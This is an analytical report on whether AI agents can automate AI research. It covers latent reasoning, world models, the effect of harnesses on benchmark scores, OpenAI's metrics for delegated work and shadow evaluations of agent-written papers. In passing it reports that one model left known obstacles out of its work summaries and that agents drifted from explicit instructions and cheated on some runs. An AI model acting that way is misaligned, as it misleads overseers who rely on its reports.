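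Some people at the frontier developers expect continual learning to be solved soon. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying he has evidence that it is less difficult than it seems, and his colleague Sholto Douglas as predicting a satisfying solution in 2026. As far as outsiders know, no frontier model yet updates its weights from each user's work. Releasing a model that did would complicate safety testing, which relies on fixed weights.

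### Reasoning without words

A transformer passes each token through a stack of layers. The last layer produces a hidden state, a list of numbers from which the model calculates how likely each possible next token is. The model then picks one token and feeds it into the bottom of the stack to start the next calculation.

One token from a vocabulary of 131,072 (2<sup>17</sup>) carries at most 17 bits of information. A hidden state of 4,096 16-bit numbers can hold up to 65,536 bits, about 3,855 times as much. If a model could pass on the hidden state instead of a token, it might not have to reduce a half-formed idea to one word.

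That ratio is only an upper bound on the gain. The numbers in a hidden state depend on one another, and tiny changes to them have little effect on later layers. A model also has to learn to write useful information into the state and read it again. Current models already pass more than written reasoning from one token to the next, because later tokens can draw on the key-value cache. But the cache only carries results to the same layer or higher ones, so a conclusion reached in the top layer can return to the bottom only through the chosen token.

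Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) tested how much text one such list of numbers can hold in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*. For a version of Llama 3.1 whose states have 4,096 numbers, they found lists from which the model could reproduce up to 1,568 tokens. But they had to find the list for each text by slow optimisation. A model that produces its states as it processes text, without this search, will probably use much less of their capacity.

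*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues at Meta, 2024) puts the idea into practice with a method called Coconut. After the question, the model enters a latent mode in which it feeds each final hidden state directly back in as the next input. After a fixed number of these steps, it returns to writing. Training starts with written reasoning, then replaces one written step with latent steps, then two, and so on. The researchers used GPT-2, a model from 2019.

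| Test | No reasoning | Written reasoning | Coconut |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 16.5% | 42.9% (25 tokens) | 34.1% (8 tokens) |
| Simple logic (ProntoQA) | 93.8% | 98.8% (93 tokens) | 99.8% (9 tokens) |
| Logic that requires search (ProsQA) | 76.7% | 77.5% (49 tokens) | 97.0% (14 tokens) |

The token counts include latent steps. Coconut did best on tasks that required searching a network of facts for the right path. The researchers found signs that a hidden state could keep several paths open at once, whereas written reasoning follows only one. On school mathematics, which is more like ordinary technical work, Coconut used fewer steps than written reasoning but did clearly worse. Training is slow because each latent step has to wait for the one before it, and results from such a small model are weak evidence about frontier models.

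Recurrent-depth models do the additional reasoning before they produce each token. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025) built one with 3.5 billion parameters for *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*. Two layers, *P*, turn the text *x* into a first representation, *e*. A block of four layers, *R*, then runs repeatedly on its own output, and two final layers, *C*, predict the next token:

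*e* = *P*(*x*)

*s*<sub>i</sub> = *R*(*e*, *s*<sub>i−1</sub>), for *i* = 1 to *r*

*p* = *C*(*s*<sub>r</sub>)

The starting state *s*<sub>0</sub> is random, and *r* is the number of repetitions. With 32 repetitions, the model runs the equivalent of 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers but stores only eight. Training varies *r*, so users can choose a larger number for a harder problem. After the model had been trained on 800 billion tokens, its score on an easy test of common sense stopped improving with more than about eight repetitions, but its score on mathematics kept improving well beyond that.

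*Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests looping at a larger scale, with models of up to 2.6 billion parameters trained on 7.7 trillion tokens of text. The models, called Ouro, reuse their layers four times and matched standard models with up to 12 billion parameters on many benchmarks. In controlled experiments, looping helped models combine the facts they had but didn't help them store more. Looping could therefore improve each step of research without giving the agent any memory of the previous month.

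No frontier model is publicly known to reason mainly in either of these ways. Written reasoning already works well, is easier to train and leaves text that people can read. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who replied to Patel, thought it very plausible that better continual learning would come from building on what models already learn within a context. He suggested this might involve something like latent reasoning, which he thought would greatly increase the risks of misalignment.

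### World models

The world models that LeCun proposes use the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. Suppose a camera films a car coming down a road past a tree in the wind. A model that predicts the next frame of the video has to predict the position of every leaf, which is nearly impossible and rarely matters. A JEPA converts each frame into a list of numbers and predicts the next list, which can omit the leaves and still include the car's position.

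If *x* is the present, *y* is what follows and *a* is an action, training reduces the error

|*P*(*E*(*x*), *a*) − *Ē*(*y*)|

where *E* is an encoder that produces the lists and *P* is the predictor. There is an easy way to cheat. If the encoder gave every scene the same list, the prediction would always be right and the model would have learned nothing. One remedy is to encode the future with *Ē*, a slowly changing average of earlier versions of *E* that training can't adjust directly.

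Assran, Bardes and colleagues at Meta (2025) trained a model of this kind, V-JEPA 2, on more than a million hours of video, then used less than 62 hours of robot recordings to teach it the effects of actions. To plan, the system encodes a picture of the goal and searches for actions whose predicted result is closest to it. In two laboratories that were new to the system, robot arms picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of attempts, and did the same with a box in 65%. Planning took 16 seconds per action, compared with four minutes for a system that predicted video. The system was sensitive to the camera's position, and its plans covered only short movements.

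V-JEPA 2 was also small, with at most 1.2 billion parameters in its video encoder, and as far as outsiders know, no leading engineering agent relies on a JEPA. A similar model could help with the metal bracket if it predicted in seconds the stress that a simulation takes hours to calculate. But deciding which problem to study is a different task from predicting what follows an action, and nobody has yet used a JEPA for months of research.

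### Whether files and long contexts are enough

Patel himself gives the best reply to the case for learning in weights. An employee may need six months to become useful, but if a context window could hold those six months, a model could learn from them as it already does within a session. Training on long tasks could teach it to use that history better. Files also have practical advantages. A team can read a note, correct it and copy it to 1,000 agents within seconds, and adding it doesn't cause catastrophic forgetting. The wiki in Google's quantum project worked this way.

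Written memory is still often clumsy. Pathways AI's *Coasean economics of agent swarms* notes that Claude's memory sometimes connects a question about fruit flies to the user's job search. The agents in the six-day experiment already had their reviewers' criticisms in writing, so more memory wouldn't have helped if the model was poor at deciding how to respond to them. Greenblatt similarly argued in 2025 that most agents failed because they were confused or bad at acting on their own, long before a lack of learning could limit them.

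Much of that has since improved faster than the critics expected. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, gives the example of mathematics. Models struggled with school competitions in 2024, and OpenAI has since announced that one solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the field's most famous open problems, in 88 hours. In November, he concluded that AI might match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and perhaps within months. METR's evidence of faster progress at Anthropic also led professional forecasters to shorten their timelines. Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, quotes Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, who moved his median date for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027.

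If the weights of OpenAI's model stayed fixed while it worked on the problem, the result is strong evidence against the claim that such models can't do anything original, but much weaker evidence about memory. Six months is about 50 times as long as 88 hours. A mathematician can also tell from the proof alone whether the attempt succeeded, so the agent didn't have to learn, over hundreds of ambiguous experiments, which results to trust.

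Not everyone thinks the newer results have closed the gap. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, now expects human-level AI in 2028 or 2029, but in April 2026 he listed continual learning and memory among the unsolved problems, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, also maintains that models are less productive because they lack some learning abilities. He says GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem, but "it can't be my video editor".

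Patel changed his forecast because he no longer thinks a model needs to learn as people do before it can automate AI research. Models with fixed weights could discover that way of learning themselves. He argues that much of AI research resembles the mathematics that models already do well, since both reward persistence and new combinations of known ideas. His friend Sholto Douglas thinks researchers could have invented the transformer two years earlier from existing ideas. A study Patel funded found that better data explained more of the progress in pre-training between 2019 and 2026 than better architectures did, so a new kind of model may matter less than LeCun or Sutton expects.

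Cindy Wu, in a response to Patel, objected that before a system can improve a score, someone has to define one that it can't exploit. Patel's best example of a good score is how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, which researchers can measure soon after training. Learning on the job is harder to score, because testing directly whether a new model learns from six months of work would take six months for each design. A search through hundreds of designs would need a faster substitute, such as Patel's suggestion of timing how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game. But a model could become very good at new games without learning how to run a laboratory.

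## How much of an agent's ability comes from its harness

One well-known benchmark tests how efficiently a model masters unfamiliar video games. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with one harness and 99.9% with another.

A benchmark score measures a model and its harness together, because the harness controls how much of the history the model receives, which tools it can call and how long it can work. In the `train.py` job, even the fastest version of the script took 11 minutes. A harness that stopped every command after ten minutes would have made it very hard for any model to check the accuracy, however well it wrote code.

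### Two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, comes from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation. It consists of small turn-based games without instructions, so a player must work out what the controls do and how to win. The score rewards efficiency by squaring the ratio of a typical human player's actions to the agent's. If the human needs 10 actions for a level and the agent takes 20, the agent earns 25%.

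OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that in July the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and the brief notes it had written with them. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. A model that had worked out which button rotates a bridge might have to work it out again, unless it had put this in its notes.

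OpenAI changed the harness to keep the model's reasoning from one move to the next and to use compaction instead of dropping old messages. On the 25 public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it used about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results for two harnesses on unpublished games. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's reasoning between requests, in a form outsiders can't read, and compacts long conversations.

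| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The two well-known scores come from different effort settings. When both harnesses use the same setting, the gap between them ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to about 80 at low effort. ARC Prize uses a single run for each score, so the small differences among the adapter's scores mean little, but the gap between the harnesses is too consistent to be luck.

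ARC Prize treats the Standard score as the comparable one because every developer's model gets the same minimal interface and has to decide for itself what to write down. It believes a future general intelligence should solve the games under these conditions. Another concern is that special harnesses can contain their designers' insight into particular games. In trials before the benchmark's release, researchers built harnesses around three of the public games. One of these harnesses raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but on a third game the model scored 0% with or without it. This is less of a concern with the Provider Adapter, since its two settings are general ones that OpenAI also uses in its products.

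Identical conditions can still be harder for some models than for others. OpenAI trains its models with access to their earlier reasoning, so they learn to use it, and the Standard harness removes it. A model trained to write fuller notes might lose less. ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet sees "a potential parity issue" when developers use different settings, but finds this acceptable if they report the settings and the cost, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

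The results table in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists Astra's 99.9% beside 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.2% for Claude Opus 5, both from the Standard harness. OpenAI discloses in a footnote that Astra used a different harness. Many reports repeated the comparison without the footnote. TNW, which published *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, later admitted that it had done so too.

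The new model accounts for more than half of the 92-point gap between Sol's 7.8% on the Standard harness and Astra's 99.9% on a different harness. Switching from Sol to Astra on the Standard harness added 55 points, and changing the harness then added the other 37. If the harness were changed first, it would add about 25 points, judging by Sol's gain on the public games, and the new model would add the other 67.

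A result from NVIDIA is harder to divide between model and harness. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on the public games using NVIDIA's AVO harness, which has a lasting memory and a supervisor that steps in when progress stalls. In its announcement, NVIDIA contrasts this with a "30% model baseline" but cautions that the comparison doesn't measure AVO's contribution, because the reasoning setting and test conditions also differed. Another system, VISTA, completed the same 183 levels with Opus 5 running in Claude Code, using 7,542 actions to AVO's 6,624. AVO's special features therefore weren't necessary for finishing the games, though they may have saved some actions.

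### Comparisons where the harness mattered little

Results on coding benchmarks are very different. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (February 2026) compared the two commercial harnesses with METR's own simple ones, ReAct and Triframe. To see whether the differences could be chance, METR resampled the results at random many times and recalculated the time horizons. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, about what would be expected if the two harnesses were equally good. With GPT-5, Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so the simpler harness looked slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

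In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, the most thorough comparison, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and the tiny mini-SWE-agent. They also repeated runs without changing anything, a baseline that earlier comparisons of this kind had not used. No harness was consistently best. Where the data could bound the difference between two harnesses, it was at most 2 to 5 percentage points. Switching harnesses changed about as many task results as rerunning the same one.

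*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found that the same model's success rate varied by at most 8 points between harnesses, while the tokens used per solved task varied by a factor of up to 40. Liu and Han found that the difference in cost between harnesses ranged from under 10% to a factor of three or four, depending on the model.

Similar results hold for work closer to research. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code on long AI research and development tasks, using Claude Code, each developer's own harness and OpenCode. Each model's best score from three attempts changed by at most 0.035 between harnesses, and the ranking of the models stayed the same. The average of the three attempts varied more, especially for Kimi, so the harness affected how reliably a model reached its best result more than how good that result was.

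Changing an agent's instructions seems to matter as little as changing its program. Chen and colleagues found that prompts about testing made a difference of at most 2.6 points. Rombaut notes that they used a minimal harness, in which only the prompt encouraged the model to test its work.

### When a harness makes a large difference

*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two versions of a harness on 169 coding tasks, giving the agent a deliberately small context window of 20,480 tokens and eight minutes per attempt. One version supplied the full conversation in order. The other shortened old tool results as the window filled and intervened when the agent repeated itself or stalled. The same model solved 43 tasks with the first version and 72 with the second. Three other models also did better with the second version, even though it was not adjusted for them.

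This helps to reconcile the coding results with ARC-AGI-3. A harness makes a large difference when it withholds or wastes something the task requires, such as memory of earlier discoveries. The commercial and open-source coding harnesses all supply the essentials, so swapping one for another usually changes little. Information can also be essential. In experiments by Wiedmann and colleagues, telling agents how to use a specialised scientific model affected their scores more than changing the size of the language model or the time limit. Extra time helped only if the agent had enough information or a capable enough model to use it.

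The order of models is much more stable across harnesses when the models are far apart in ability than when they are nearly equal. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026), three models ran in three harness configurations on 100 coding tasks, and changing the configuration reversed the order of two models in six of nine comparisons. But the models were chosen because they were nearly equal on a public leaderboard, and such models can easily change places because a score on 100 tasks has a standard error of about 4.6 points when the true success rate is 70%. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026), two strong models each solved one or two fewer problems out of 80 when moved to OpenCode, while strong and weak agents were 50 to 80 problems apart.

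That weakens Raschka's guess that GLM-5 would roughly match GPT-5.4 if it had a harness like Codex. The guess could still be right if the two models are already close, or if one of them works unusually well or badly with its harness. Liu and Han found a few such pairings. OpenCode was 8 to 9 points behind on one model and 14 points ahead on another.

None of these coding comparisons tests the larger claim about search systems such as AlphaEvolve. They compare different versions of much the same loop.

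### Why a test gives a lower bound

Testers use the word elicitation for the effort they make to bring out the most a model can do, through better prompts, tools, harnesses and computing budgets. If a model succeeds at a task, it clearly has the ability in that harness. If it fails, it might still succeed in another. In symbols, if *S*(*m*, *h*) is the true success rate of model *m* in harness *h*, then

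*S*(*m*, *h*) ≤ max<sub>*h*′</sub> *S*(*m*, *h*′)

where the maximum covers every harness that anyone could build within a given budget. Nobody can try them all, so a test measures something on the left-hand side, and the right-hand side may be far higher. Anyone who took GPT-5.6 Sol's 13.3% as its limit would have been wrong by a factor of nearly three, with no change to the weights. This is a serious problem for a claim that a system could not do some harm, and one reason why developers' safety frameworks include margins.

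The bound holds only if the successes are genuine. An agent may have seen the answers in training or found a way to cheat, so METR used a language model to scan its runs for cheating and reviewed the suspicious ones by hand. The best score from many harnesses also tends to be too high because it is partly luck, as is the best score from many training scripts. If ten harnesses are equally good and each score has an independent standard error of 3 points, the highest score will on average be about 4.6 points too high. Testers can remove this bias by measuring the winning harness again on fresh tasks.

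In 2023, Tom Davidson and colleagues proposed a common unit for such gains in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. Their unit, the compute-equivalent gain, is the factor by which training compute would have to increase to produce the same improvement. If each doubling of training compute adds 5 points to a score, a harness that adds 10 points is equivalent to two doublings, a gain of 4. Most of the techniques they surveyed, which included prompting, tools and some extra training, had gains of more than 5, and some more than 20. Those figures are for the much weaker models of the time, many of which had not been trained to use tools.

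The results for Astra allow a similar comparison, with reasoning effort in place of training compute. Even maximum effort did not make up for the Standard harness discarding earlier reasoning. Going from low to maximum effort on that harness added 45 points, while switching to the Provider Adapter at low effort added 80. Even with no reasoning effort, the adapter scored 34 points higher than the Standard harness at maximum effort and cost slightly less.

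If horizons double every four months, a harness that lengthens a model's horizon by 20% is worth about one month of progress. METR's comparison found no significant gain, but it included so few long tasks that it could easily have missed a gain of that size.

### Models trained with their harness

Training can make a harness's rules less necessary, but a model trained in one harness may also come to rely on that harness's features, so removing them hurts its performance more. OpenAI's models seem to have lost points on ARC-AGI-3 for this reason.

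There is only weak evidence that a developer's own harness works best for its model, though such training should have that effect. *Harness or Model?* (2026) ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 80 private tasks, in Anthropic's own harness and in an independent one called deepagents. Anthropic's was 9 points worse on 61 tasks involving whole code repositories and 23.7 points better on 19 programming-contest tasks. Across all 80 tasks, it was about 1 point worse, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. GPT-5.5 showed no clear average difference either. In *Beyond Final Scores*, Kimi's average rose by 0.055 when it moved from Claude Code to its own harness, and by nearly as much, 0.046, when it moved to OpenCode, which Kimi's developer didn't build. These results suggest that models learn habits that work in any competent harness.

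It is less clear whether the gains are shrinking as models improve, because the answer depends on how they are measured. On ARC-AGI-3 at maximum effort, retained reasoning and compaction added 25 points to Sol's score and 36 to Astra's. They multiplied Sol's score by 2.9 but Astra's by only 1.6. They also closed 29% of Sol's gap to a perfect score and 96% of Astra's. The two models played different sets of games, which is another reason these results can't show whether the gains are shrinking.

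Better models can also build parts of the harness themselves. When ARC Prize gave Astra a sandbox for running code, Astra wrote a maze solver for one game. It then added programs to handle combat, predict the movements of patrols, and check its predictions against what happened. The harness only had to supply a place to run them. But a model with fixed weights can't keep its own records between calls, so the harness has to store them. With Astra, OpenAI introduced an experimental feature in Codex that lets the model keep notes across context windows and search the earlier ones. This addresses the losses from repeated compaction, but it still depends on the model writing useful notes and thinking to look for them.

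### An experiment that could decide it

To separate the contributions, researchers can run every model in every harness several times. *MedicalHarness* (2026) does this for medical tasks and divides the variation in scores into four parts: the model, the harness, the interaction between them, and differences between repeated runs. The interaction matters because a harness can be better for one model and worse for another. Suppose two models, each with the same score every time, get these results:

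| | Harness 1 | Harness 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 60% | 55% |
| Model B | 80% | 70% | 75% |
| Average | 65% | 65% | 65% |

Both harnesses average 65%. One model averages 55% and the other 75%, each 10 points from 65%, which contributes 4 × 10² = 400 to the total variation. Each score also differs by 5 points from what its row and column averages would predict, and this interaction contributes 4 × 5² = 100. The "harness share" combines the harness effect with the interaction, so it is 100/500, or 20%, even though neither harness is better on average.

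Liu and Han have already done much of this for ordinary coding. Testing the rival views of autonomous research would require tasks that take days, older and newer models, and harnesses ranging from a bare loop to a team of agents with an evaluator and a shared record. Every combination would need the same total computing budget, since otherwise a team of agents might do better just by making more calls. If better models are enough, the harness share should be smaller for the newer models than for the older ones, and the bare loop should catch up with the elaborate harnesses. If the system around the model matters most, the elaborate harnesses should keep their advantage, and it should grow with the length of the task. Four models, four harnesses, 20 tasks and three runs of each combination would make 960 runs, costing about $1.9 million at $2,000 per run.

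## Whether present agents do research or only the engineering within it

Without an experiment on that scale, the best evidence about present agents comes from records of their daily work and a few smaller tests. The companies that sell the agents have the most detailed records. In 2026, OpenAI published two sets of measurements of its own research staff. They clearly show that the staff have handed a great deal of work to agents, but it is harder to tell how much of that work is research.

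### What OpenAI counted

The simplest measure is how long the agents run. OpenAI counts eight hours of running as one agent-workday. Agents' total hours overtook those of the research staff in June, and by mid-August OpenAI was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Infobae (2026) reports that in October each researcher's agents ran for the equivalent of 5.7 workdays per calendar day, eleven times as much as in May. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports that the typical research employee's output had already risen 124-fold between December and August.

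An agent that keeps working but makes no progress also adds to these totals, so OpenAI's success rates are more informative. In October they reached 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% for tasks that would take four to eight. An agent acting as a classifier judges whether each task succeeded.

In the September analysis, OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, which could greatly affect the success rate. Suppose 30 of every 100 tasks had uncertain outcomes and agents completed 46% of the other 70. The true success rate across all 100 could then be anywhere from 32%, if all the uncertain attempts failed, to 62%, if they all succeeded.

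A change in what researchers delegate could also raise the figures. Suppose agents succeed at 70% of routine tasks and 10% of awkward ones, and do not improve. If routine tasks grow from 20% to 60% of what researchers hand over, the overall success rate rises from 22% to 46%. But in September OpenAI said researchers were delegating longer and higher-level tasks than before, which would lower the success rate and hide some of the models' improvement. Progress on fixed test suites over the same months also makes it unlikely that changes in delegation explain the whole rise.

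OpenAI's figures vary widely by kind of task. The table adds two figures reported in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Kind of task | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
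| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

If agents were good at engineering and poor at everything else, the last row would be near the top. Inference code runs a finished model for its users, and writing it is difficult but fairly ordinary engineering. Perhaps success depends more on how much of a large, unusual system an agent has to understand before its change will work. A monitor can work from a single run, while serving code has to fit the system around it. That is a guess, because OpenAI's categories weren't designed to test it.

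The tasks near the top of the table have already changed how people work. 24tv.ua's *OpenAI випустила GPT-6 Astra* reports that Aidan Clark, an OpenAI vice-president, described using earlier models to supervise the training of GPT-6 Astra. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours where researchers could get help with a broken experiment. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team has stopped holding them.

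A success rate below one half can still save time, because a failed attempt uses only the time a researcher spends checking it. If a task would take a person three hours and the agent's attempt takes half an hour to check, delegating it at March's success rate of 23% saves an average of 0.23 × 3 − 0.5 = 0.19 hours, or about 11 minutes. At October's 46%, it saves 53 minutes. For a six-hour task that takes an hour to check, the rise from 13% to 35% turns an average loss of 13 minutes into a gain of 66. The real gains may be larger, since a failed attempt often contains something useful and a researcher can correct many others with brief advice.

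They may also be smaller, because the calculation assumes that half an hour is enough to find the faults. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports that some apparently finished work at OpenAI contained mistakes that took people a lot of effort to correct. Reading the agent's own summary may not help much because, as thezvi notes from the system card, GPT-6.2 Astra was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work.

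### Who had the ideas

A task of a few hours is usually part of someone else's project, so OpenAI also asked researchers where the projects' main ideas came from. They credited people with nearly all of them, and the exceptions came from pre-training. Pre-training researchers named only people's ideas as central to GPT-6 Astra, but for GPT-6.2 Astra, one credited Codex with key insights that came up while they were working together.

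The change is small, but it is to the model's architecture. Developers settle the architecture before pre-training, so an agent's idea about it could affect everything that follows.

OpenAI's researchers still believe they are better than agents at choosing which ideas to test. One had no confidence that this would last. Others complained about "AI slop", work that looks plausible but needs close review before the company commits a large amount of computing to it.

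According to an Anthropic index of its agents' role, Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development as of August 2026. Claude leads a task if it can complete most of it from a general instruction while a person supervises, which is nearly the same as Epoch AI's rating of 4. This is weaker than the word "leads" suggests, because somebody else can have chosen the task. None of the tasks Anthropic measured ran with full autonomy. Anthropic is also assessing its own product, and could use a high figure as both an advertisement and a warning.

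### Handing over a whole research question

The six-day experiment described earlier was meant to test the part that these records miss. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) call their method a shadow evaluation. They give an agent the central question of a good unpublished paper, so it can't look up the answer. The people who later grade the agent's paper have spent months on the same question.

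Submitting an agent's paper to a conference would be an easier test but a much less reliable one. NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, twice had two committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the successes. If each poor paper has a 10% chance of acceptance, there is an 88% chance that at least one of 20 will be accepted.

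Each agent had $3,000 for calls to the model, further credit for graphics processors, a computer of its own and the open web. One worked on a question about personas and the other on TabPFN, a foundation model for tables of data. Both used Claude Opus 4.8, which had done best in trial runs, and both completed all the engineering without human help. The original researchers gave the papers these marks:

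| | Personas | TabPFN |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 out of 4 | 1 out of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Significance | 2 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Originality | 3 out of 4 | 2 out of 4 |
| Overall | 2 out of 6 | 1 out of 6 |

The agents had more trouble testing ideas than coming up with them. Originality got the highest mark in one paper and tied for the highest in the other, and the agents' first proposals closely resembled the directions the original researchers had taken. But the agents tested these proposals on small datasets that they had made up or picked by hand. When the proposals failed, the agents treated the failure as a finding, although the tests were too weak to show whether the proposals worked. A human researcher with the same ideas would probably have asked for better data.

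Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours of a 144-hour project. After that they kept revising but never fundamentally changed direction, and their own reviewers never recommended acceptance in dozens of rounds. The agents also drifted from explicit instructions about how long to explore, how often to get a review and how long the paper could be, so both papers broke the conference's submission rules.

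The agents could propose a hypothesis and build the experiment, but they were poor at deciding what evidence would settle the question and at recognising that they needed to start again. So the difference between what they did well and badly in this experiment wasn't the difference between engineering and ideas.

A different harness might have prevented some of these failures. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the work on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, the harness OpenAI built for it, and saw nearly all the same failures. The failures are therefore not peculiar to one model or harness, though an elaborate system of planners and critics might still correct them. The models are also a generation old, and success on OpenAI's tasks has been rising so fast that a result from the summer may be a poor guide to what agents can do the following spring.

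Many forecasts expect AI to speed up research because people will hand whole projects to agents and judge the results. In the experiment, two researchers did this with their own questions, and nothing the agents returned advanced their work.

### When somebody supplies the score

Agents appear to do much better when the question comes with a way to score the answer. Kirgis and colleagues' survey of earlier work includes an experiment in which agents searched for faster ways to train a small language model. The experimenters reported that the agents beat the human record they started from. The survey also includes an experiment by Wen and colleagues on an alignment research problem, how to train a strong model when only a weaker one is available to supervise it. Agents working in parallel did better than people who had worked on the problem for a limited time. This is a real problem, but a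 program could score each attempt by the strong model's performance.

The most striking example is from mathematics. thezvi reports in *AI #196* that Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in the field. The proof is in Lean, and Anthropic has since used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. This is best treated as a claim until mathematicians have examined it. But if the Lean statement correctly expresses the hypothesis, Lean can check the proof without anyone having to read even the shorter version. No equivalent program can check whether a paper about personas used suitable data.

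*Act As a Real Researcher* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) tries to test whether agents have the habits of a good researcher. People ranging from undergraduate interns to senior doctoral students set its 82 tasks, based on the trouble they had had with agents. A person should find the tasks straightforward. Some require an agent to disagree with its instructions, or to recognise that a line of work is a dead end.

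The best combination, Claude Opus 4.7 with mini-swe-agent, succeeded at 56 of the 82 tasks, or 68.3%:

| Category | Solved | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mindset (independent judgement) | 10 of 13 | 77% |
| Interaction (tools and colleagues) | 16 of 21 | 76% |
| Context (knowledge of the field) | 22 of 34 | 65% |
| Hands-on (code and experiments) | 8 of 14 | 57% |

Agents scored 20 points lower on engineering than on judgement, the reverse of what Kirgis and colleagues found, but with only 13 tasks in one group and 14 in the other, the difference could easily be chance. The judgement tasks also come with test scripts, so whoever wrote the scripts had already decided what good judgement was. Recognising a dead end in a task built around one is much easier than recognising it on the third day of a project that might still work. And since people chose tasks that agents had struggled with before, 68.3%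 isn't an estimate of how much of an intern's job an agent could do.

Wang and colleagues also emphasize that the tiny harness beat Claude Code, which scored 62.2% with the same model. The difference was five tasks.

The data-selection experiments by Ding and colleagues fall between a scored task and an open question. People fixed the model, the training method and the score, while agents decided which research directions to pursue, drop or combine. Before testing a direction, an agent had to write down a hypothesis and what result would count against it. Another agent then analysed the result without seeing the hypothesis, so it couldn't skew its analysis towards the expected answer.

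A small model trained on data chosen this way solved 14 of the 30 problems in a 2025 mathematics competition at least once in 32 attempts, compared with 10 when trained on randomly chosen data. The gain is small, but the agents never saw results on that competition while they were working. The complete system also beat simpler ways of organising the agents by an average of 2.6 points across four hidden tests.

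Rules like these might well have helped the agents that worked on the two unpublished papers, since a written rejection condition makes it harder to present a weak test as a finding. But Ding and colleagues' agents got a score after every experiment, and the score stopped rising when a direction was unproductive. In the shadow evaluations, the closest thing to a score was a critical review, and the agents responded by adding caveats.

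### What faster engineering does to the whole

As calculated earlier, if people still do 5% of the work, a laboratory can run at most 20 times as fast, however fast its agents are. Waiting for experiments limits the speedup in the same way.

In the `train.py` job, the six extra runs took 2 hours and 45 minutes of processor time. If a person would have spent three hours reading, editing and debugging, the total would be 5 hours and 45 minutes. An agent that does those three hours of work in 18 minutes still has to wait for the runs, so the total falls only to 3 hours and 3 minutes. Doing the reading, editing and debugging ten times as fast therefore makes the job less than twice as fast.

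In general, if agents do a share *f* of the work *s* times as fast, the overall speed rises by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Computer designers know this as Amdahl's law. It gives the following results:

| Share of the work | Agents ten times as fast | Agents infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.3 times | 1.4 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |

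The share has to refer to time spent before the agents arrived. Agents also do a lot of work that nobody would have paid a person to do, such as watching every training run all night, which can make the share look much larger than it was. An elevenfold rise in agent hours can therefore come with only a small gain in speed.

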